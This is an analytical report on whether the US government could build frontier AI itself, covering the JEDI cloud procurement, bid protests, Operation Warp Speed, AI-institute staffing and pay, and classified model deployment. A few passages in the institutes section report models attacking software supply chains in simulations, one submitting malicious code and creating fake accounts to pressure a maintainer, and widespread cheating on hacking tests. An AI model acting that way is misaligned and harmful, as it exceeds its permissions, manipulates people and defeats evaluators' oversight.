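In September 2017, the Defense Department decided to buy cloud computing (computers and storage rented over the internet) for the whole military. Several large companies already sold it, and the department had the money and legal authority to buy it, but signing contracts that lasted took until December 2022.

### Two competitions in five years

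By mid-2018 the Defense Department had more than 500 separate clouds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense’s JEDI Cloud Program*. It wanted one that everyone could share for unclassified, secret and top-secret work, and called the project JEDI, for Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure. The contract guaranteed only $1 million but could be worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The whole contract would go to one company, which gave every losing bidder a strong reason to sue.

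The department published its final request for bids on July 26, 2018, and Oracle protested its terms on August 6, before any contract was awarded. Oracle later alleged that officials with ties to Amazon had biased the contest in Amazon's favor. IBM protested in October. GAO, which also hears bid protests, had turned down both companies' protests by December, and Oracle lost again in federal court the following July. The department kept evaluating bids during these cases, so they probably caused little delay.

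By spring 2019 only Amazon and Microsoft were left, and officials expected to choose between them in August. In July President Trump said he would ask for a close look at complaints about the contract, and Mark Esper, the new defense secretary, ordered a review. Microsoft won on October 25. Amazon sued in November, arguing that the evaluators had made serious errors and that Trump's hostility to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced them. On February 13, 2020, a judge froze the contract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amazon’s Protest of DoD’s JEDI Cloud Computing Contract* (2020).

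Two months later, the DoD Office of Inspector General published its *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020), based on more than 80 interviews and a search of 31 gigabytes of email. It concluded that the selection process had followed the rules and that the people who chose Microsoft had not felt pressured to do so. But the White House claimed a privilege that kept some witnesses from answering questions, so the inspector general couldn't determine how far the White House had been involved. The report also found that two officials had broken ethics rules. The judge had meanwhile found that Amazon would probably prove an error in the evaluation of one part of Microsoft's proposal. These findings are compatible, because an agency can follow the required process for two years and still lose the contract over an error in evaluating part of one bid.

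In April 2021 the court let Amazon pursue its claim of political influence, which could have made the case much longer. The department canceled JEDI on July 6. Officials in the new administration had concluded that the system would be outdated as soon as it was deployed, according to a New York Times report summarized in ETCentric's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI Contract, Reveals New Cloud Initiative*. The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), let several companies compete for each order. Lopez (2022), in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*, reports that the department took another 17 months to award it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on the contract, which was worth up to $9 billion.

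Amazon's lawsuit, the most famous part of this story, accounts for only about 20 of the 63 months. The department had already taken 25 months to make the first award, and it needed 17 more to hold a second competition that nobody stopped in court. The lawsuit also happened partly because the department chose a single winner. Splitting the work among several companies from the start might have avoided most of the litigation.

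### What the department used while it waited

The military still had cloud computing while JEDI was stalled. After the injunction, the department moved some JEDI engineers to finding other cloud services for the offices that had planned to use JEDI first, its chief information officer told FedScoop in 2020. Many of those offices went to Cloud One, an Air Force service. Bloomberg Government's *What Comes Next If The Pentagon Strikes Down JEDI Cloud?* describes other agencies starting their own clouds and hoping to connect them to the shared one later. For several years, the delay led to more separate clouds, although JEDI was meant to reduce their number.

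The Pentagon's AI center was one of the offices that had been waiting. "The lack of an enterprise cloud solution has slowed us down," its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said in remarks that HSToday reported in 2020. He too turned to Cloud One. Nobody seems to have measured how much time his center lost, and later spending suggests that much of the department could manage without a shared cloud. By September 2026 it had committed only about $1 billion under JWCC, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). (DefenseScoop had reported more than $3 billion in orders in 2025, but an order's full value can include work that the government hasn't yet paid for.)

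Commercial computing changed a great deal in the meantime. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $17 billion in 2017 to $80 billion in 2022. CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* notes that customers increasingly spread their work over several providers, which weakened the case for awarding the contract to one company. Google researchers published the transformer three months before the project began, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the department awarded the replacement contracts.

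### The steps of a large purchase

JEDI went through the steps that the FAR and related laws require for most big competitive purchases.

| Step | What officials do | JEDI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Define the need, secure the money and choose a type of contract | From September 2017 |
| Market research | Ask companies what they can offer and publish drafts for comment | October 2017 to July 2018 |
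| Solicitation | Publish the final request, with the criteria for choosing a winner | July to October 2018 |
| Evaluation | Score the bids, drop the weakest and negotiate with the rest | October 2018 to October 2019 |
| Award | Sign the contract and explain the decision to the losers | October 2019 |
| Protest | Defend the decision before GAO or a court | November 2019 to July 2021, after earlier protests in 2018 and 2019 |
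| Security authorization | Check the supplier's systems and formally accept the remaining risk | Partly before the award, partly after |

Each procurement step is reasonable on its own. JEDI officials received hundreds of comments and questions on their drafts and had to judge each bid on nine factors, including whether the service would work in a war zone. But most steps can't start until the previous one finishes.

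GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) measured how long the Defense Department takes from solicitation to award. The median for all contracts above $250,000 fell from 41 days in fiscal 2019 to 32 in 2022, so most purchases are faster than federal buying's reputation suggests. But the median for contracts of $50 million or more rose from 185 days to 255. The department took a median of 322 days to award stand-alone contracts worth at least $250 million. For JEDI's type of contract, which fixes the terms so that agencies can place orders later, the median for large competitive awards rose from 185 days to 308.

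These figures leave out the planning before the solicitation and any protest after the award. *Procurement Administrative Lead Time*, a planning table from Marine Corps Installations West, starts a little earlier, when the contracting office accepts a finished request, and allows 365 days for any purchase above $50 million.

Skipping competition saves less time than one might expect. In 2022, the median time to award a stand-alone contract of at least $50 million was 262 days with competition and 207 days without. The two groups of contracts covered different purchases, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that pricing, negotiation and internal approvals take most of the time. An AI project that could pick its supplier without competition would still have to go through those steps.

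Placing an order on an existing contract saves the most time. The department's median time for orders of $250 million or more was 129 days, which is much faster than 322 days but still slow by the standards of AI companies. xAI says it built its first 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis in 122 days.

### Buying chips that go out of date

Companies train frontier models on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia, the main supplier, has recently released a new generation every one to two years. Suppose an agency writes a request for the newest accelerator on the day it goes on sale. It would sign a contract a year later, going by the Marine Corps table, and a protest that takes GAO's full 100 days would extend the wait to 15 months. By then, the chip's successor will have been on sale for three months if generations last one year. If they last two, the agency will have nine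 months before the successor arrives, and some of that time will go to delivery, installation and security checks.

A delay as long as JEDI's would be far worse. Nvidia's best AI chip in 2017, the V100, had a peak speed of about 125 trillion operations a second in the arithmetic used for training. The H100, which reached customers in late 2022, had a peak speed of nearly 1,000 trillion. An agency that specified machines in 2017 and received them five years later would have got chips about an eighth as fast as the newest ones.

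Renting avoids much of this problem. JWCC lets the department buy cloud services at or below commercial prices, including products introduced after the contract was signed. A state AI project could sign a similarly broad contract early and order newer chips under it as they appeared. But the supplier would still need to have tens of thousands of those chips free, and private labs reserve much of that capacity far in advance.

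### Bid protests

A losing bidder can protest to GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. If it protests to GAO soon enough after the award, work on the contract normally stops until GAO decides, though the agency can override the stop if it shows that the need is urgent. GAO has 100 days to decide, and it met that limit in every protest it decided in fiscal 2025, according to its annual report (GAO 2025). The court has no such limit, and Amazon's case ran for well over a year and a half without a final ruling.

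Bid protests are rare and becoming rarer. Companies filed 1,658 cases with GAO across the whole government in fiscal 2022, while the Pentagon alone made 57,081 awards above $250,000. GAO's *Bid Protests* (2025) reports that filings fell by about 32% over ten years. In 2025 GAO upheld only 14% of the protests it decided on the merits, but protesters got some relief in 52% of cases, mostly because agencies agreed to correct something without waiting for a ruling. Some of those agencies had made mistakes, and others may just have wanted to avoid further delay. Agencies don't have to give a reason, so the number in each group is unknown.

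One recent protest was about satellite terminals. The Air Force told bidders that their terminals had to be certified by the time they submitted proposals. ATP offered a certified terminal for $300 million, but the Air Force chose one for $180 million that still needed certification. GAO upheld ATP's protest, partly because ATP said it would have offered a better terminal if it had known that certification could come later. By then work was under way, and the Air Force declined to reopen the competition, saying that the delay would harm national security. It could refuse because GAO's decisions are recommendations, though agencies nearly always follow them.

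Congress put a "loser pays" provision for some failed bid protests into the 2026 defense authorization act. *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), a Washington Technology article by three lawyers at Covington & Burling, finds no sign of the wave of frivolous protests the provision was supposed to stop. Lawyers who may handle such cases have an interest in the rules, but GAO's numbers support them. For a state AI project, the exceptions matter more than the average, because its contracts would be among the largest the government had ever signed, and a company that lost one would have a strong reason to spend a few million dollars on lawyers.

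### How much depends on the buyers

Agencies with the same rules can get very different results. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (2023), the economists Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi compared prices for the same kinds of goods across 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. Some officials bought for more than one organization, which let the economists separate the effects of officials from those of organizations. Together, the two explained about 60% of the variation in price. The effective ones made bidding cheaper and easier for suppliers.

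Zachary Liscow, Will Nober and Cailin Slattery found something similar in American road building. For *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2023), they surveyed state transportation officials and contractors and compared their answers with highway resurfacing costs. States whose staff were rated neutral for quality paid almost 30% more per mile than states whose staff were rated moderately high. Each additional bidder was associated with costs about 8% lower. These are correlations, and a state with difficult roads might have both high costs and unhappy contractors.

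Both studies examine prices for fairly standard things, not how quickly a government can buy something new. They still suggest that a state AI project would gain a lot from a small, experienced purchasing team. If the government cut the rules but lost the people who know how to use them, the project could end up no faster.

### Operation Warp Speed

Agencies can buy much faster in an emergency if they have money and permission to waste some of it. In May 2020 the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort of the health and defense departments to get COVID-19 vaccines made within months. It backed six vaccine candidates using three technologies and ordered doses long before anyone knew which would work.

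| Company | Technology | First large order, 2020 | US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | May, up to $1.2 billion | Never |
| Novavax | Protein | July, $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| Pfizer | mRNA | July, $1.95 billion | December 11, 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | July, about $2 billion | Never |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | August, about $1 billion | February 2021 |
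| Moderna | mRNA | August, about $1.5 billion | December 18, 2020 |

Vaccine makers normally finish their trials, apply for approval and only then pay for large-scale production. Because the government would cover the loss if a vaccine failed, most of these companies built production lines and filled vials while the trials were still running. Groves had used the same method at Oak Ridge. Backing several technologies proved essential, since relying on the protein vaccines alone would have meant waiting until the summer of 2022 for a vaccine.

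The program used other transaction agreements for several big orders, including Pfizer's, so officials could negotiate terms with each company and skip many standard clauses and accounting rules. But Moderna's August order came about as quickly under an ordinary FAR contract, because the FAR lets agencies limit competition when a need is urgent. The looser agreements helped, but the emergency and the money from Congress probably mattered more.

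Pfizer took no government money for development. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he wanted to "liberate our scientists from any bureaucracy", and the government would pay only for authorized doses. Moderna accepted close to a billion dollars for development, worked closely with officials, and finished one week after Pfizer. This is only one comparison, but the government's involvement does not seem to have delayed Moderna much.

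The program's target was 300 million doses by January 2021, but the government had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. In the rush, a contractor's factory in Baltimore contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Even so, two effective vaccines were ready within eleven months of the virus's genome becoming public, much faster than most experts had expected.

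Its conditions are hard to repeat. Thousands of people were dying each day, so Congress supplied billions of dollars quickly, and few politicians would have punished an official for backing a vaccine that failed. Regulators had a clear test for success, and years of research had already brought mRNA technology close to use. The companies also needed a guaranteed buyer, because no sensible firm would otherwise have produced hundreds of millions of doses of an unproven vaccine. AI labs, by contrast, already build enormous data centers before they know whether revenue from the next model will cover the cost. The government would be offering to carry a risk that private investors are, for now, eager to take.

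Warp Speed was also a purchase. Private companies designed and made the vaccines, so the program is better evidence of what the state can do as a customer or director of private firms than of what it can do in its own laboratories.

### Frontier AI contracts and the new rules

The Defense Department has used the same kind of agreement to buy AI. In June and July 2025 it signed deals worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes for national security work. It committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the start. Civilian agencies got access that August, when OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the government their chatbots for $1 for a year. These deals show that officials can buy a finished commercial product quickly, at least when the seller charges almost nothing. The four defense agreements were worth at most $800 million in total, less than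 the cost of one large AI data center.

Other transactions have limits too. They let an agency move from a successful prototype to full production without a new competition, which makes them attractive for large purchases. In early 2018 the Pentagon used this route to offer REAN Cloud, a cloud-migration company, up to $950 million. It cut the ceiling to $65 million after criticism, and in May GAO upheld Oracle's protest because the prototype agreement had not properly provided for the production deal. A state AI project that grew from a small prototype to billions of dollars would invite the same challenge.

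President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in April 2025. The rewrite is meant to cut each part to what the law requires plus a few essential rules, and to move other advice into optional guides, according to the White House budget office memo *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services*. Agencies started using the new text before the formal rulemaking. Another April order told the Defense Department to prefer commercial products and other transaction agreements. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a reorganization that puts related weapons programs under a single executive with more freedom to move money among them.

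None of this would have helped JEDI much. The Competition in Contracting Act and other laws require competition and allow protests, and rewriting the regulation can't remove those laws. A rewrite also doesn't change who bids, who sues or how many winners officials choose. Optional guides may also come to be treated as mandatory, as happened to the GPS engineers Pahlka describes, who were stuck with a piece of software that such a guide had only suggested.

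There is little evidence on whether the changes have made buying faster. GAO's detailed figures stop in 2022. In October 2024 the Pentagon dropped its central tracker of award times for its largest contracts, though it now reviews award times every quarter using other data (GAO). In fiscal 2025 agencies made new awards more slowly and spent more through existing contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026). This may be partly because the White House had told them to buy more through shared contracts, and that year's staff cuts could also have had an effect.

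JWCC's successor is running late. In 2025 a Pentagon official planned to ask for bids in the first three months of 2026, but the department didn't publish the request until September. The contract is for the largest cloud companies and could be worth $21.6 billion over ten years. The department expects to award a companion contract, for smaller suppliers, in the third quarter of 2027.

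## Hiring and pay: the American and British AI institutes

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each set up a public body to test frontier AI models. Neither trains such models, but both recruit from the small group of people that a state AI project would need. Although the leading labs are American, Britain's AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the American one, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

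Unusually high pay doesn't explain the British institute's size. Its top advertised salary is £145,000 (roughly $190,000), slightly below the ceiling on ordinary US federal salaries. A senior researcher can earn several times as much at a private lab.

### How the two institutes recruit

The British institute began as a government taskforce and sits inside a ministry. The AI Security Institute's *About* page describes it as designed "like a startup in the government", with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the country's public AI computers. In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers. Several of its leaders came from the labs. Geoffrey Irving, its first chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Irving has since left the institute, and Leung became vice-chair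 in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Britain pays technical staff at its AI Security Institute an ordinary civil-service salary plus an allowance, which raises their pay without changing the scale for everyone else. The institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement, lists a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395 at the highest level. Pension contributions add about £21,600.

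Applicants for technical jobs take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for this work and will sponsor their visas.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. In September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the institute is now officially CAISSI. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, none of which is hiring, and lists US citizenship as a requirement for employees.

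| | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million, roughly $85 million | About $15 million in 2026, a third of it borrowed |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of the British total |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical offers | Federal scale, up to about $197,000 for most jobs |
| Nationality | Almost any, for technical jobs | US citizens only |
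| Technical vacancies listed | None | None |

Congress gave CAISI only $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion, as a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted when it asked for more. The rest of CAISI's money is a loan from a federal technology fund. A draft House bill would have authorized $100 million, but Transformer reports that a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million in the bill that advanced. If each researcher were paid $1 million, CAISI's appropriation would cover ten researchers and leave nothing for computers.

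### Tests, a pause and two changes of direction

AI companies let the British institute test many of their models before release. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* also describes free testing software, grants for 60 alignment projects, and a measurement showing that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months.

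In September 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute had left internet access on during a cyber test that July, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute disclosed the incident, published an investigation in October and tightened its security. The episode was embarrassing, but it also shows a public body working with frontier models and making the kind of mistake that private labs make.

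CAISI has done useful work with much less money. It tested models jointly with the British institute in 2024. CyberScoop reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's work with NIST uncovered two new security flaws. An intruder could have combined them with a known attack to take control of computers that an AI agent was using.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced expanded testing agreements with companies in May (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). The same month, the Commerce Department removed a description of some of those agreements from its website. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting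 director since.

On June 2 Trump signed an order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for testing models' hacking ability. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI keep publishing where possible.

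By November CAISI staff were also informally reporting to a White House office, according to former officials quoted in an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). NIST has continued to post its assessments of Chinese models, and in November it released draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so the story's claim that CAISI has stopped publishing its research is too broad. The pause seems to have mainly affected reports on American models.

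CAISI also had little say in the year's biggest decisions. It had apparently tested at least one of Mythos and Fable days before the government restricted them, but according to Transformer, presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders had most of the influence. A researcher thinking of leaving a lab for CAISI would probably worry about that lack of influence as much as the salary.

The British institute has had political trouble too. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government broke up the ministry that housed it. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes twelve months, or about three generations of frontier models (Computer Weekly). The institute still kept publishing new tests through the autumn.

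The comparison suggests that the American institute could be several times larger even under the existing pay ceiling, if it had more money and could hire foreigners. But two institutes are a small sample, and £145,000 is a more competitive offer in London than in San Francisco, where salaries are generally higher.

### Grades, ceilings and the time to hire

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each. A new employee's grade depends on the job and their qualifications, and they move up the steps mainly through length of service. The government adds a percentage for expensive cities. By law, the total can't exceed a rate on the separate scale for senior political appointees ($197,200 in 2026). In San Francisco, where CAISI has an office, most steps in the top grade are capped at this limit. NIST uses broader pay bands instead of grades,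 but the same limit applies.

Agencies have some ways around it. They can pay a limited number of senior scientists up to about $228,000. With approval from the White House budget office and the government's personnel office, they can pay up to about $253,000 for a "critical position", and more if the president agrees. The law limits the whole government to 800 of these positions. Agencies can also offer recruitment bonuses, but if a large bonus takes someone over the yearly limit on total pay, they receive the excess later. Congress has made bigger exceptions for particular jobs, such as doctors at veterans' hospitals, who can earn up to $400,000, the same as the president.

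Federal hiring is also slow. A manager describes the job, personnel staff assign it a grade and advertise it, and applicants answer questions about their experience. Personnel staff then screen and rank the applicants before the manager sees a list. After interviews, the chosen candidate gets a provisional offer, a background check and then a final offer. The process took about 101 days on average in fiscal 2023, against a target of 80. Since December 2023 agencies have been able to skip the ranking for many AI jobs, which helps, but a security clearance can add months.

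At private labs, new PhDs often receive twice the federal pay ceiling and senior researchers five times or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Under the 2026 ceiling, that is about $400,000 for new PhDs and about $1 million or more for senior researchers. OpenAI's stock awards reportedly averaged around $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth over $100 million.

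Federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect a company whose shares they own, unless they get a waiver. So a researcher joining from a private lab may have to give up unvested shares and sell others that have no public market.

A state project that hired 500 researchers at $1 million a year each would spend $500 million a year on them. That is 5% of a $10 billion annual computing budget, and a budget of that size would be modest for a frontier developer. Paying the federal maximum instead would save about $400 million a year, but the savings would disappear if the people willing to work for that salary wasted an additional 4% of the computing budget.

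The rule is therefore a bigger obstacle than the money. To change it, Congress, whose members earn $174,000, would have to agree to pay 500 civil servants two and a half times as much as the president. Members might agree in an emergency, but in ordinary times opponents could easily attack them for voting yes, and the first failed training run would lead to hearings about the salaries.

### What happened to the government's software engineers

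The US government has recruited skilled technologists at ordinary federal pay before. HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans could buy health insurance under President Obama's new law, opened on October 1, 2013, and barely worked. Six people enrolled on the first day. Dozens of contractors had built parts of the site, but nobody was clearly responsible for making the whole work.

The White House brought in a small group of engineers from Google and other companies. They set up monitoring to show which parts of the site were failing, and ran short meetings twice a day to assign the most urgent repairs. By early December the site could handle 50,000 people at once, and about eight million had signed up for insurance by the following April. Federal rules didn't let the engineers volunteer for long, and even in a national political crisis the quickest way to hire them was through a private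 contractor, which put some of them on its payroll for much less than Google paid.

In 2014 the US government created two permanent teams of technologists. 18F, in the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, sold its help to other agencies. The US Digital Service, in the White House, sent small teams to fix important systems. Jennifer Pahlka, the critic of federal procedure, helped found it. Both 18F and the Digital Service hired people for limited terms, usually two years with a possible extension. Many recruits accepted a pay cut because the work was important and temporary.

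Both teams lasted about a decade. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump turned the Digital Service into the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. In February the new management fired about 40 of the service's staff, and another 21 resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to damage public services. On March 1 the administration abolished 18F. Agencies also dismissed employees still on probation, who are the easiest to fire, and so lost many recently hired AI specialists.

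By December 2025 the administration was recruiting technologists again through the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 engineers and other specialists for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia agreed to take part, for instance by considering participants for jobs after their terms end. The offer resembles the Digital Service's original one, but applicants now have reason to doubt that the job will last two years.

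Programs with two-year terms are good for repairing software and modernizing agencies, but they would suit a frontier AI team less well. A researcher who leaves takes a lot of unwritten knowledge about which experiments failed and why, and a competitor would be eager to hire them.

### Cowen's argument

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that talent and salaries rule out state development of frontier AI. He reasons that progress at the frontier depends on a fairly small number of exceptional people, and that private labs pay them far more than law and politics allow a government to pay. Most of them would therefore stay at the labs, and a state project would have to rely on weaker researchers.

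If the government took over the labs instead, it would inherit the staff but might not keep them, as Schneier and Sanders acknowledge in their plan. Even if it closed every other American lab, researchers could still go abroad, move to another industry or retire. Those who have made millions from lab stock can be selective about where they work.

The British institute is a partial counterexample. Irving and others with experience at frontier labs accepted government salaries, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that many top industry researchers have sought university jobs despite much lower pay. They want freedom to choose their problems and publish the results. The British institute offers both, along with early access to models from several rival companies. A secret state project racing to build AGI couldn't let researchers publish freely and probably couldn't give them much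 choice of problems. It would also need many more people than the British institute, which tests models and has a little over 100 technical staff.

Cowen's argument is therefore strong against a civil-service agency but hardly applies to private firms under state direction, because their researchers stay on private payrolls. DuPont's engineers on the Manhattan Project and Moderna's scientists in Operation Warp Speed didn't have to fit into government pay scales.

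### Could a contractor-operated laboratory pay enough?

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory that the Commerce Department would fund and an outside organization would run. It would be a "federally funded research and development center", the legal form that most of the Energy Department's laboratories use, so it could recruit more quickly and pay more than a civil-service agency. It would mostly test models, develop standards and advise on export controls. It would not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, but a government project that did could in principle use the same legal form.

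A contractor-operated laboratory is exempt from the General Schedule, but not from every limit on pay. The government normally reimburses the contractor for each employee's compensation only up to a cap, which was about $671,000 in 2025. Agencies can make exceptions for scientists and other specialists, and the contractor can add its own money. The laboratory could therefore match what private labs offer many new PhDs, but it would need exceptions for most senior researchers.

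It would also need a much bigger budget than such centers usually get. The Federation's example of a full-size laboratory is the Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That is roughly $186,000 per person to cover salaries, benefits, buildings and everything else. A laboratory on that budget would be allowed to make $1 million offers but could afford very few of them.

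Setting one up takes time. The Commerce Department would first have to show that no existing center meets the need and that it has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. Its cybersecurity center took 17 months to get from the first public notice in April 2013 to a signed contract in September 2014. An existing laboratory such as Los Alamos could start sooner. The Federation also mentions worries that the Energy Department has come to micromanage its laboratories, so a contractor's freedom can shrink over the years.

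This reply shows that Cowen's conclusion is too strong, at least as a claim about law. Congress could create a laboratory that paid near-market salaries, and the salaries would cost little compared with the computers. It is less certain that Congress would keep funding those salaries every year, and no contractor-operated laboratory can offer stock that might multiply in value.

### If AI did the research

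Another reply is that a state project might not need many researchers. AI agents can already write code and run experiments, and the labs are trying to automate more of AI research. If agents did nine-tenths of the work of the 500 researchers, the project would need only 50 people. At $1 million each, their pay would total $50 million a year, and the government might find 50 people willing to serve for reasons other than money.

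The state would first have to get the agents, though. Private labs are likely to develop the best ones, and can use them for months before selling access. Katrina Mulligan has said that OpenAI controls which models it deploys, which suggests that a government contract wouldn't necessarily give the state earlier access. The government could try to compel access, but its project would then depend on private labs for its most important input.

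The labs would get the same savings. If everyone has plenty of automated researchers, the advantage goes to whoever can run more of them and give them more chips for experiments. Computing power would then matter more and salaries less. This would help a government willing to spend heavily, but only if Congress approved the money and the government could buy the chips before they went out of date.

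The people who remained would still need to be very good, because they would have to choose which results to trust and notice when an agent is faking progress. The British institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability, and its own incident that month began as a routine evaluation. A laboratory running thousands of AI researchers at once would have far more work to check. If each human supervisor directed many times more computing power than before, private labs would have good reason to pay supervisors even more, and a salary ceiling of $197,200 would be harder to defend.

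## Classified computing: clearances, air gaps and the pace of engineering

Even if a state AI project could pay market salaries, it might have to work in secret, on computers that outsiders can't reach. US intelligence and defense agencies now run commercial language models on classified systems, which provides some recent evidence of what that involves.

Microsoft built the first of these air-gapped AI services for US intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that its engineers started in 2022 and took 18 months. They overhauled an AI supercomputer in Iowa and put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network that only the US government could use. The service went live on May 2, 2024, nearly 14 months after GPT-4's public release, but intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. Microsoft (2025) announced in January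 2025 that the service was authorized for top-secret work.

OpenAI's next classified deployment was on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The company agreed in January 2025 to put a reasoning model on the machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Venado had opened in April 2024 and was moving to a classified network in May 2025, according to the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

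GPT-5.2 took much less time. Microsoft offered it to commercial customers on December 11, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), and it reached the company's secret and top-secret government clouds on January 15, 2026 (Microsoft, *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*, 2026).

| Model and system | Public release | Classified use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Microsoft's isolated cloud | March 2023 | Live in May 2024, authorized in January 2025 | 14 months, or 22 to authorization |
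| o3, Venado | April 2025 | Running by late August 2025 | About 4 months |
| GPT-5.2, Microsoft's classified clouds | December 2025 | January 2026 | 35 days |

The gap is shrinking for finished models, though there are only three cases and the dates come from the organizations involved. Microsoft had to do much of its early work only once. After it had an approved cloud, it could add a new model without rebuilding everything. Newer suppliers said in 2026 that the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*.

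Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants even faster deployment. His January 2026 strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, calls for using the latest models within 30 days of their public release. GPT-5.2 nearly met that target, but it arrived only six days after Hegseth signed the strategy, so the earlier preparation was probably the reason.

### Available and in use

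A model can be available in a classified cloud long before many people use it. A month after Microsoft's announcement, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was still the only model in the military's classified systems. In May the Pentagon approved eight companies to deploy AI on its secret and most highly classified networks but didn't say when their models would arrive, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In September a senior official still described the spread of frontier models to those networks as a plan, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026).

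Replacing a model takes time too. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September 10. It had moved its work on Maven, the military's main AI system for intelligence and targeting, months earlier.

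Some of the delay has causes other than secrecy. In June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). An official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect GenAI.mil to other software or to an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, but missing connections like these would seriously hamper a lab whose researchers rely on AI agents to write code and run experiments.

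Private labs use their new models internally before releasing them, so a state project that relied on released models would be further behind than the 35-day gap suggests. But agencies can sometimes get early access. Breaking Defense mentions reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos before its public release.

### What an engineer finds inside

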